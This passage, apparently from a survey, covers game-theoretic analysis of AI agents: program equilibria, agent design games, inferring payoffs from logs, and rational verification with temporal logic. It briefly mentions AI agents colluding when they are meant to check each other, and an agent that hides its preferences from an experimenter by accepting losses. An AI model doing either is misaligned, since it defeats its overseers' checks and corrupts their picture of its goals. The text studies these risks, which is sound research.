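Submitting programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, and there are many more. Tennenholtz's general result is a folk theorem, which is game theorists' term for a result that nearly any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. An agent's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, any profile of independent mixed strategies that gives every agent at least its threat point can be the outcome of a program equilibrium. The programs again compare texts. If the texts all match, each program plays its part of the profile. If one differs, the other programs punish its owner by holding that agent to its threat point.

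In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 0.30. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 1 expects

0.30 + 0.50q − 0.20p,

which is at least 0.30 when q ≥ 0.4p. Agent 2's condition is p ≥ 0.4q. Together they admit 60% of all pairs of probabilities between 0 and 1, where the original game had a single equilibrium. One of the new equilibria has agent 1 always cooperating and agent 2 cooperating only 40% of the time, which gives agent 1 0.30 and agent 2 0.72. Knowing that the agents are in a program equilibrium therefore establishes only that each expects at least 0.30, and either owner could have secured that alone by submitting a program that always defects.

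Text comparison is a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that rely on it defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. It proposes programs that instead search for a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem from mathematical logic implies that when both programs do this, both searches succeed if the programs allow long enough proofs, even though the reasoning looks circular.

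Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proofs about a large neural network may be out of reach, and study programs that simulate each other instead. The simplest such program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. A program that always defects would get only 0.325 against one of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can support every outcome that gives each agent more than its threat point if the programs share a source of random numbers. They also prove that without a shared source, it cannot support everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. An analyst may therefore need to know whether the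 agents share random numbers.

Most deployed agents have only partial information about each other. They might query each other, or know only that they come from the same family of models. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. The model reduces to Tennenholtz's setting when information is perfect and to the ordinary game when there is none. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that the replicator dynamic selected. Duclaux and colleagues interpret this cooperation as collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other, so a designer might want to limit what the agents can learn about each other. The experiments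 used a small, fixed set of programs and don't establish how much transparency real language-model agents need to collude.

### When owners choose the agents

Before any agents meet, their owners decide which ones to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this decision as a separate game, the agent design game. An owner's actions are the available models, prompts and tools, and the owner's payoff is what it expects to earn when its agent meets the others, minus the cost of the agent.

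In the main example, two owners use agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and owner 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs are invented and are not on the usual scale. Owner 1's payoff is listed first.

| Owner 2's choice | Owner 1 picks the expensive model | Owner 1 picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
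| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The only equilibrium is for both owners to choose cheap models and for owner 2 to add the tool, which gives each owner 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool. An evaluator could test that pair of agents, find that they work well together, and certify them, but the certificate would not stay valid, because owner 1 could gain 0.93 by switching to the cheap model and owner 2 could gain 0.81 by switching to the cheap model with the tool.

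Some parts of this prediction can withstand larger payoff errors than others. Owner 1 does better with the cheap model than with the expensive one by at least 0.93 whatever owner 2 does, so an analyst can rely on that choice unless the payoffs are off by more than about 0.46. Given that choice, owner 2 also prefers a cheap model by a wide margin. But the tool is worth only 0.05 to owner 2, so errors of just over 0.025 could reverse the prediction about the tool. Owner 1 would then get 4.62 instead of 3.90. The analyst can be fairly confident that both owners will choose cheap models, but should make no firm claim about the tool.

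Madmon and Tennenholtz also build an agent design game from recorded negotiations between 13 older language models. In its only equilibrium, the owner whose agent makes the opening offer chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. If a platform allows only Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, the equilibrium total rises by about 11%. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is allowed too, there is another equilibrium in which both owners choose it, and the total is lower than with no restriction.

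The 11% improvement is a difference of about 0.008 between two totals. Each total combines two estimated payoffs, so errors of just over 0.002 in each of the four estimates could erase the improvement.

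## Inferring agents' payoffs from what they do

An analyst who does not know the agents' payoffs may still have a log of what they did. In inverse game theory, researchers look for payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium. With a single agent, this is close to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a reward from demonstrations. The main difficulty in both is that many different payoffs explain the same behaviour.

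### Many games fit the same play

Payoffs that are the same for every outcome would explain any behaviour, as described in the section on computation. Ruling them out still leaves a lot of ambiguity about the agents' actual payoffs.

Suppose an analyst sees each agent in the two-agent game play C with probability 10/11, independently of the other. Let g be what an agent gains by playing C instead of D against a cooperator, and h what it gains by playing D instead of C against a defector. The true values are g = 0.02 and h = 0.20. An agent that randomises at equilibrium must be indifferent between its actions, so

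(10/11) g = (1/11) h.

The log therefore determines only the ratio of g to h, which is 1 to 10. Values of 0.05 for g and 0.50 for h would fit equally well.

Payoff differences of −0.02 and −0.20 would give the same mixed equilibrium as the original game. For example, the payoffs could be 0.58 for mutual cooperation, 0.60 for a lone defector, 0.30 for a lone cooperator and 0.10 for mutual defection. This is a version of Chicken, in which each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. Unlike in the original game, one agent cooperates and the other defects in each of the other two equilibria. If someone replaced agent 2 with a program that always defects, agent 1 would defect in the original game but cooperate in this one.

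The log also doesn't show which outcomes the agents prefer. If we add 0.40 to both payoffs each agent can get against a defector, every comparison between an agent's own actions stays the same, but mutual defection now gives each agent 0.70 and is the best outcome for both.

Payoffs remain ambiguous when the agents' play is correlated. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses an existing description of the correlated equilibria of games with two agents and two actions each. If no action is dominated, these equilibria depend only on the signs of the payoff differences and each agent's ratio of g to h. A log of correlated play can narrow down the payoffs even less than a log of independent play. For example, if the agents both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half, the log is consistent with any game in which each agent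 wants to match the other, whatever the ratios.

### Estimating every table that fits

Researchers have often resolved this ambiguity with a rule that picks one payoff table, such as choosing the one that predicts the most random play. More recent work estimates the whole set of tables that fit. An analyst can then narrow the set with outside knowledge. If the assumption about behaviour is correct, any prediction that holds for every remaining table also holds for the true one. In the example, suppose the analyst knows that each agent wants to match the other. Without knowing the size of any payoff, the analyst can then predict that an agent will cooperate if it is more than 10/11 sure that the other will.

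In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) work out how many observations are needed to estimate the feasible payoff set. Two players with n actions each play a fixed equilibrium of an unknown game, with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the analyst sees independent samples of their actions. The estimated set must be within d of the true one, meaning that every payoff table in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most d in each cell. The analyst counts how often each player used each action and keeps every table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium, a condition that can be written as a list of linear inequalities.

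In the worst case, no finite number of observations is enough to determine which payoffs are consistent with an exact equilibrium. If both agents always cooperate, the analyst can conclude only that defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff no higher than cooperating does. If agent 1 instead defects once in a billion rounds, the two actions must give it equal payoffs. With any realistic log, the analyst could not distinguish these cases, yet they allow very different payoffs.

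Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each action a player uses has probability at least π. The required number of observations is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / d²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The term with π is the time it takes to see every action in use, and the other is the time it takes to measure the frequencies.

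If the players are only at an ε-equilibrium, the assumption about π is unnecessary. For small d, the number of observations is of the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (d²ε).

Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The estimate gets harder as ε shrinks because rare actions then matter more. Suppose ε is 0.01 and agent 1 defects against a constant cooperator with probability q. Its average loss from defecting can be at most 0.01, so it can lose at most 0.01/q each time it defects. That limit is 1 when q is 0.01, but it rises to 2, the whole payoff range, when q is 0.005. The analyst therefore has to measure a probability of about half a percent accurately to know which payoffs to exclude.

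This precision applies to the boundary of the set, not to the true payoffs. Even with unlimited data, the set includes constant payoffs and, in the example above, the reversed game. An analyst who picks a payoff table from the set has no bound on its error, so the 2ε bound from the previous section cannot be used. The theorem also requires strategies that never change. Barbara and colleagues leave learning agents for future work.

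In *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022) infer payoffs from logs of agents that are still adjusting their actions. They assume that each agent's payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights. Each new action should do at least as well against the others' last actions as the agent's previous action would have. A linear program finds all the weights that make the worst violation of this rule as small as possible. A repeated action satisfies the rule whatever the weights are, so it gives no information about them. A log of agents that have stopped changing their actions is therefore useful only if the analyst also assumes that they have reached an equilibrium.

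### Explaining play without finding the true payoffs

Finding payoffs that fit an equilibrium can be easier than finding the equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, treat the search as a contest. One side chooses payoff parameters θ to make the observed profile x look as rational as possible. The other chooses deviations y to make it look as irrational as possible:

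min over θ, max over y of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)].

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except agent i. The sum is the total the agents could gain by deviating individually. If it is zero, the parameters explain the play. When each agent's gain is a convex function of θ, as it is for ordinary payoff tables, simple gradient methods solve the problem efficiently, even though finding an equilibrium of the same game may be intractable.

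Goktas and colleagues extend this approach to games that move through a series of states, where nobody can write down the payoffs of whole strategies. The analyst needs a simulator that plays out the game and shows how the results change with the parameters. The number of steps is polynomial, but the bound on it grows like 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. If the analyst has only samples of play, the method must find payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the samples on average. This again involves computing an equilibrium, so Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a point that small adjustments cannot improve.

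They tested the basic method on 500 artificial games of each kind. In the market games below, sellers set prices and buyers spend fixed budgets. Buyers with linear preferences treat goods as substitutes, those with Leontief preferences need them in fixed proportions, and those with Cobb–Douglas preferences spend a fixed share of their budget on each. The "gain" columns give the average total the players could still gain by deviating under the inferred parameters.

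| Buyers' preferences | Only budgets unknown: true values found | Gain | Budgets and valuations unknown: true values found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0.0018 | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Leontief | 36.8% | 0.2240 | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 100% | 0.0004 | 99.6% | 0.0004 |

When preferences were linear and both quantities were unknown, the method usually arrived at wrong parameters that still fit the observed play well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an analyst has found the true payoffs, unless they know that only one set of payoffs can fit the play in the assumed type of game.

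Goktas and colleagues also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers and consumers and used the model to forecast hourly prices. Its forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. But according to their description, they trained the final models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on data from January 2018 to December 2020, so a third of the test period was also in the training data. The model could also forecast well without the right payoffs, because the test covers the same market under much the same rules.

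### Paying agents to reveal their payoffs

An analyst who can change the incentives can learn much more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, consider a principal who watches agents play a repeated game and initially knows only that their payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They do not assume that the agents play an equilibrium. They assume instead that each agent's total regret over T rounds is at most C√T, for some constant C, counted separately for each signal it receives. Each round has four steps:

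1. The principal chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action of each agent.
2. The principal sends each agent a private signal.
3. The agents see their signals, but not the payments, and choose their strategies.
4. The principal observes the strategies, and each agent gets its usual payoff plus the payment.

With one agent, the principal needs no signals. The payments must average 1 across the agent's actions. After each round, the principal lowers the payments for the actions the agent has been playing and raises the others. This is a zero-sum game in which the principal tries to minimise the agent's total payoff, including payments. Because both sides have low regret, their average play comes close to equilibrium, where the payments exactly cancel the agent's preferences between actions. In the two-agent game, if agent 2 always defects, the principal offers agent 1 an average of 1.10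 for C and 0.90 for D. Both actions then earn 1.20, and the difference in payments shows that D is worth 0.20 more than C without the payments.

A learning agent responds to past payments as well as the current one, so if we simply raise the payment for C until the agent switches, it may switch late. Its regret may even be negative, meaning that it has done better than any fixed action would have, and it can then play badly for many rounds without exceeding the regret bound.

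With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It signals to each of the other agents which action to play and pays them 2 for complying. Since their ordinary payoffs differ by at most 1, complying is always better by at least 1, so an agent with low regret rarely disobeys. The principal gives the agent under study a special signal and runs the one-agent procedure on that agent. It repeats this for every combination of the other agents' actions.

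The procedure recovers every payoff to within ε, apart from amounts that depend only on what the other agents do. The principal therefore learns the sizes and signs of g and h, which it could not learn from equilibrium play, and can compute the game's equilibria and apply the 2ε bound. But it still can't tell whether the agents would rather both cooperate or both defect, so it can't judge which equilibrium is better for them.

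The number of rounds is at most a polynomial in C and the number of joint actions, divided by ε². In the two-agent game with C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula in the proof gives about 51 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 2,500 here. The problem gets much harder with more agents, because the required number of rounds grows at least almost in proportion to the number of joint actions, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. The total payment grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

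Once the principal has learned the game, it can compute the outcome it wants and pay the agents to stick to it. Zhang and colleagues add slightly more than 2ε to each promised payment, so that the agents still prefer to comply if the payoff estimates are off by ε.

For AI agents, the regret assumption is probably easier to defend than an equilibrium assumption but still excludes some important cases. An agent that recognises that it is in an experiment could accept losses to hide its preferences. The payments must also matter to the agent in the way the model assumes. This is plausible for a trading program that maximises profit, but less clear for a language-model agent whose prompt doesn't mention the payments.

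### What mistakes reveal

An agent that always chooses its best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, if costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study this in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. They assume that the follower chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is the action's payoff and λ measures how rational the follower is. This is called quantal response. The payoff difference between two actions is then

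v(C) − v(D) = (1/λ) ln(P(C)/P(D)).

With λ = 8 in the two-agent game, the follower cooperates 54% of the time when the leader plays C and defects 83% of the time when the leader plays D. The formula recovers g = 0.02 and h = 0.20 from these frequencies. A perfectly rational follower would always copy the leader, so the analyst would learn only that g and h are positive.

Wu and colleagues show that if the leader can see the follower's exact probabilities, the leader needs only as many queries as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only sampled actions, the number of queries also grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the follower's rarest response. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers can need exponentially many queries.

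Payoffs from actions that a rational follower would never choose can matter greatly. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the follower always gets 0.9 from a risky action and 1 from a safe one. If the follower chooses the safe action, the leader gets 0.9 from A and 1.1 from B. If the follower chooses the risky action, the leader gets 100 from A and −99 from B. Against a rational follower, the leader should play B. But a follower with λ = 8 chooses the risky action 31% of the time, so the leader loses about 30 on average by playing B and gains about 32 by playing A.

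These results depend heavily on λ, which Wu and colleagues assume the leader knows. If λ were 8 but an analyst assumed 4, every estimated payoff difference would be twice its true size. When λ is high, followers almost never make the mistakes that reveal their payoffs. At λ = 100, a follower in the two-agent game would cooperate with a defector about once in 485 million rounds. Wu and colleagues tested their method only on artificial games, and used 10 million queries per game when comparing games of different sizes.

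Different assumptions about behaviour can also lead to very different inferred payoffs. If an agent plays C with probability 10/11 at an exact equilibrium, it is indifferent between C and D. Under quantal response with λ = 7.6, a value estimated from experiments with people, the same frequency implies that C's expected payoff is 0.30 higher than D's. Quantal response assumes that agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, which is not guaranteed to hold for language-model agents.

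A log can sometimes rule out one of these assumptions. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues build one estimator that assumes correlated equilibrium and another that assumes agents choose each action by quantal response to each other's last action. Under the second assumption, two agents' simultaneous actions are independent in the long run, so it cannot explain the log in which both agents cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest. Correlated equilibrium explains that log perfectly.

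### Do inferred payoffs predict behaviour in a new game?

A payoff table covers only the actions of its own game. To predict behaviour in a new game, an analyst therefore has to explain the old payoffs in terms of something both games share, such as how much an agent values money or the other agent's welfare.

Several explanations may fit the same behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.80 instead of 0.60, while the other agent's payoff drops from 0.60 to 0.10. Suppose agent 1 cooperates anyway. It may count the other agent's payoff as worth at least 0.4 of its own, since 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.60 equals 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10. It may instead value keeping a promise at 0.20 or more, or expect retaliation in later rounds. In a new game that is played once, with no promises, an agent that cares about the other's payoff may still share,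 but one that only fears retaliation has no reason to. More data from the original game may not distinguish these explanations, but changing one feature of the game at a time could.

Even in the original game, inferred payoffs can be a poor basis for new predictions. Barbara and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi, who note that without further restrictions, such as a unique equilibrium, strategies computed from inferred payoffs may perform arbitrarily badly under the true payoffs.

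Language-model agents are convenient subjects for testing whether inferred payoffs transfer to new games, because a researcher can run the same agent many times. A good test would fit the payoffs on some games, hold them fixed, and predict the agent's choices in games with different incentives, opponents and wording. The predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming the agent will repeat its past choice frequencies. The test should also vary how the agent decides, since the model in Kang's experiments reliably followed a cooperative plan only when a program compared strategies for it. Payoffs fitted to its behaviour with and without the program could differ, even though the model and the stated payoffs were the same.

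Inferring payoffs can also be circular. If an analyst infers payoffs by assuming that the agents are in equilibrium, then checks the same log against those payoffs, the agents will appear to be in equilibrium. When any payoffs are allowed, every log passes this check, so it is informative only if the analyst restricts the payoffs beforehand. In the audits that Hartline describes, for example, only the seller's cost is unknown, so a seller can still fail by having high swap regret at every possible cost. But passing such an audit shows only that past behaviour fits payoffs of the assumed form. To support a prediction, the analyst must test the inferred payoffs on behaviour that was not used to infer them.

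## Formal verification under the assumption of equilibrium

A designer who is still building a system has no logs from which to infer payoffs, but may know which actions the system allows and what each agent is supposed to achieve. Rational verification, introduced in the first section, uses this information. The designer writes each agent's goal as a logical formula, and a program checks whether a property holds when agents with those goals play an equilibrium.

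### From every run to every equilibrium run

The method extends model checking, which engineers routinely use on hardware and embedded controllers. The designer describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them. A program then checks whether every run, meaning every infinite path through the states, has the required property.

Designers often write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are G, "at every moment from now on", and F, "now or at some later moment". For example,

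G (request → F reply)

means that every request eventually gets a reply. GF p means that p happens again and again, without end.

In rational verification, each agent also has a goal in LTL. Its payoff is 1 if the run satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise, so it is indifferent between two runs that both satisfy the goal or both fail it. A strategy is a deterministic finite-state machine that reads what everyone has done so far and outputs the agent's next action. The agents are in equilibrium if no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing its strategy alone. The program then checks whether the property holds on at least one equilibrium run, or on all of them, and ignores all other runs.

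### Two agents and one file

Suppose two agents share a file that simultaneous writes can damage. Odd rounds are agent 1's turn and even rounds are agent 2's. In each round, each agent writes or waits. An agent that writes alone succeeds, whoever's turn it is. If both write, the platform saves the write of the agent whose turn it is and permanently revokes the other's access.

Let w₁ and w₂ mean that agents 1 and 2 write, and s₁ and s₂ that their writes succeed. Each agent wants to keep succeeding, so the goals are GF s₁ and GF s₂. The safety property is

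G ¬(w₁ ∧ w₂),

which means that the agents never write at the same time. Ordinary model checking rejects this system, because both agents could write in round 1.

The property holds on every equilibrium run. An agent that writes only on its own turns always succeeds on those turns and never loses access, so it can achieve its goal whatever the other does. If both agents wrote at the same time, one of them would lose access and miss its goal. That agent could have done better by keeping to its own turns, so the run cannot come from an equilibrium. An equilibrium also exists, since neither agent can do better when both keep to their own turns.

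If agent 2's goal is F s₂ instead of GF s₂, it needs to succeed only once. Agent 1 can then write in every odd round while agent 2 writes in rounds 2 and 3. They write together in round 3 and agent 2 loses access, but it has already achieved its goal, and agent 1 achieves its goal too. Neither agent can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, and the certificate fails because the designer got one letter of one agent's goal wrong. The 2ε bound for payoff errors has no counterpart here, because each goal is either achieved or not, with no margin to absorb an error.

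The certificate also depends on the platform's rules. Suppose both agents have their original goals, but the platform rejects simultaneous writes and never revokes access. It is then an equilibrium for both agents to write in every round. Neither ever succeeds, but neither has a reason to wait, because an agent that waited while the other kept writing would not succeed either.

*Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* objects to using Nash equilibrium in verification because it assumes that each agent fully knows the others' strategies. The objection applies even to the original version of the example. Suppose agent 2 is certain that agent 1 will wait in round 1, which would be consistent with agent 1's goal. Agent 2 then sees no harm in writing in round 1. Both agents could therefore write in the same round, even though both are rational and each knows that the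 other is.

### How the check works and what it costs

The program does not have to list every strategy, because Gutierrez and colleagues describe equilibrium runs in terms of punishment. An agent can fail its goal on an equilibrium run only if the others can still stop it from achieving that goal, whatever it does differently at any point. For each possible set of successful agents, the program deletes every state and transition from which one of the remaining agents could escape punishment. It then looks for a run through what is left that satisfies the successful agents' goals and the property in question. To check that a property holds at every equilibrium, the program looks for an equilibrium run that violates it.

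In the file example, neither agent can stop the other from achieving its goal while the other still has access, so the only possible outcome is that both succeed. The agents never write simultaneously in a run where both keep succeeding.

With LTL goals, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential, of the form 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The goals account for most of the running time, because the program has to turn each one into an automaton that tracks progress towards it, and a goal of length n may need about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 5, that is about four billion. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the system and exponentially with the number of agents. No polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem can exist, and unlike the hardness results for payoff tables, this result does not depend on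 unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Gutierrez and colleagues show that simpler goals reduce the cost considerably. A GR(1) formula ("general reactivity of rank 1") has the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ),

or "if all the a's keep happening, then all the b's keep happening". GF s₁ is a simple case. F s₂ is not in this form, but the designer can add a flag d that stays on after agent 2's first success and write the goal as GF d. The table also covers mean-payoff goals, in which each agent maximises its long-run average payoff.

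| Agents' goals | Property | Does it hold at some equilibrium? | Does it hold at every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial space |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial space |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | coNP |

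Ordinary model checking of LTL properties also takes polynomial space, so in two of these cases assuming equilibrium adds little to the theoretical complexity.

For mean payoffs, a run can come from an equilibrium if each agent's average payoff is at least what the others could hold it to after any deviation. As with Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs, many runs meet this condition. If the two-agent game repeats forever, any repeating pattern of play that gives each agent an average of at least 0.30 can come from an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues show that a verifier can also check, with the same theoretical complexity, whether some equilibrium gives the agents a total payoff above or below a threshold. By repeating this check with different thresholds, the verifier can estimate the total payoffs of the best and worst equilibria.

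All these results assume that the agents see everything that happens. If there are more than two agents and some cannot see everything, the problem becomes undecidable for LTL goals, so no algorithm can solve every case.

### What the EVE tool can handle

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a program that carries out these checks for LTL goals. The user describes each agent by rules of the form "if this condition holds, the agent may take this action". EVE determines whether an equilibrium exists and whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. It can also construct the strategies for an equilibrium.

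One of EVE's test cases is a group of servers that keep copies of the same data. Each server either serves clients or exchanges updates with the others, and its goal is to exchange updates again and again. EVE confirmed that at every equilibrium, at least one server keeps returning to its clients. The table gives EVE's running times on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

| Servers | States | Transitions | "Some equilibrium" check | "Every equilibrium" check |
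|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 36 s | 26 s |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 634 s | 336 s |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

With four servers, two competing tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, took about 9 and 55 minutes respectively for the second check. In another test, eight agents voted on access to shared data. That model had only nine states but 1,280 transitions, and the "every equilibrium" check took about 12 minutes. These models are tiny compared with real software. A faster computer would help only slightly, because adding a sixth server multiplied the time by at least 13.

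A small model can still expose a design fault. In one example, two robots must cross a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles to reach opposite corners, and each must move at every step. In one layout, no equilibrium lets both reach their corners without a crash, because one robot has nowhere to move back and forth while the other passes. A slightly different layout fixes this. On 7 × 7 grids with 21 random obstacles, EVE took 49 seconds on average to check whether a crash-free equilibrium existed.

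Strategies in this method cannot randomise, so a game may have no equilibrium. Any property then holds vacuously in every equilibrium, so a user should first check that one exists. The answer also depends on what the agents can observe. In one family of games, EVE found an equilibrium where PRALINE and MCMAS found none. EVE lets strategies respond to the other agents' actions, while the other two tools let them respond only to the resulting states.

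### One fixed agent against rational others

A developer usually controls only one of the agents and wants to certify that one. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* studies this case. The developer's agent, called Leader, follows a known finite-state machine. The developer knows the other agents' goals but not their strategies, and checks whether Leader achieves its objective against every rational response, meaning every equilibrium among the other agents once Leader's strategy is fixed.

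The paper argues that the goals of a person or a complex robot may be easier to write down than a model of their behaviour. It verifies Leader's machine by building it into the game, so that Leader has no choices left, and then checking every equilibrium of the new game.

Suppose agent 1 in the file example is Leader and writes exactly on its own turns. It keeps succeeding whatever agent 2 does, so ordinary model checking can certify that agent 1 achieves its own goal. But whether the agents are guaranteed never to write at the same time depends on agent 2's goal. This property holds against every rational response if agent 2 wants GF s₂, but not if agent 2 wants F s₂. A developer can therefore assume rationality only for the properties that need it.

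How hard it is to verify a property under the assumption of equilibrium depends on how payoffs accumulate. The problem is coNP-complete with mean payoffs. It is undecidable in energy games, where each agent must keep a resource such as fuel or money from falling below zero. With discounted payoffs, which economists usually assume, it is at least as hard as a long-standing problem with no known algorithm. Checking that a fully specified strategy profile is an equilibrium is much easier, and takes polynomial time for all these payoffs if the profile is deterministic.

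The paper also considers subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible history. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out, but it does not remove the bad equilibrium on the platform that rejects simultaneous writes, since neither agent would ever gain by waiting.

With mean payoffs, a game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a strategy for Leader can pass the check simply because it leaves the other players with no rational response. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this "the temptation of chaos". The proposed remedy is to require the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, meaning every ε-equilibrium for the smallest ε that the game allows. This is probably harder to check than the original problem, but still far easier than verification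 with LTL goals.

Nash equilibrium also does not cover agents that deviate together. Brice suggests strong secure equilibrium as a better model for protocols among agents that do not trust each other. At such an equilibrium, no coalition can harm another agent without harming one of its own members.

### The fit to language-model agents

A language-model agent meets neither of the method's main requirements. Its owner gives it a prompt instead of a formula. In the file example, an instruction such as "save your results to the file" could mean GF s₂ or F s₂, and the certificate depends on which one the agent pursues.

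The agent's strategy is finite only in a technical sense, because a model with 100,000 possible tokens (pieces of text) and room for 100,000 of them in its context could have about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. The agent's random sampling is another obstacle. Brice reports that if players maximise their expected payoffs and can randomise, no algorithm can decide in general whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given limits, even if all rewards come at the end.

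*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies the choices a language model makes when prompted, without assuming that it has particular goals or is rational. Its tool starts from a formal description of a task, presents each reachable state to the language model as a prompt, and adds only the states that the chosen action could lead to. It then runs an ordinary model checker on the recorded states and choices. The language model must choose from the current state alone, with no memory of earlier ones, and the certification may not hold for an updated model. The approach also covers only one decision-maker, while rational verification depends on how several agents would respond to one another.

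Little work connects the two fields. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found no earlier work that used formal verification of strategic behaviour to check that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its system checks individual messages as the agents send them, which is faster than formal verification but does not cover every possible run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents by combining results about their parts.

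For now, rational verification is more useful for testing a platform's rules than for certifying the agents that use it. A designer can list the few actions that the platform allows, try several plausible goals for each agent, and look for equilibria that cause harm. In the file example, the designer would find that revoking access does not deter an agent that has finished its work, and could instead block writes made out of turn. But finding no harmful equilibrium would not certify the agents, because they may have a goal that the designer did not try or may not play an equilibrium.

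### Contracts that assume no equilibrium

An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G that the component must meet whenever A holds. It does not describe what incentive the component has to meet G. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

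In the file example, separate contracts could require agent 1 to write only in odd rounds and agent 2 to write only in even rounds. If both agents comply, they never write at the same time, whatever their goals are, so the certificate still holds when GF s₂ is changed to F s₂.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses an operation called the quotient to derive the contract for a new component. Suppose the whole system has contract (A₁, G₁) and an existing component has contract (A₂, G₂). The new component may assume A₁ and G₂, and must ensure G₁ and A₂ only when both assumptions hold. This is the least demanding contract under which the combined system satisfies (A₁, G₁). For example, if agent 1 already guarantees to write only in odd rounds, agent 2 must never write in the same round as agent 1, which it can ensure by writing only in even rounds.

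Contracts can also depend on each other. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each learning agent relies on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. This circular reliance can work for safety obligations, which forbid something from ever happening. If each agent complies as long as all the others have complied so far, no agent can be the first to break its obligation. The same reasoning fails for promises to act eventually, because two agents that each promise to write once the other has written can both wait forever.

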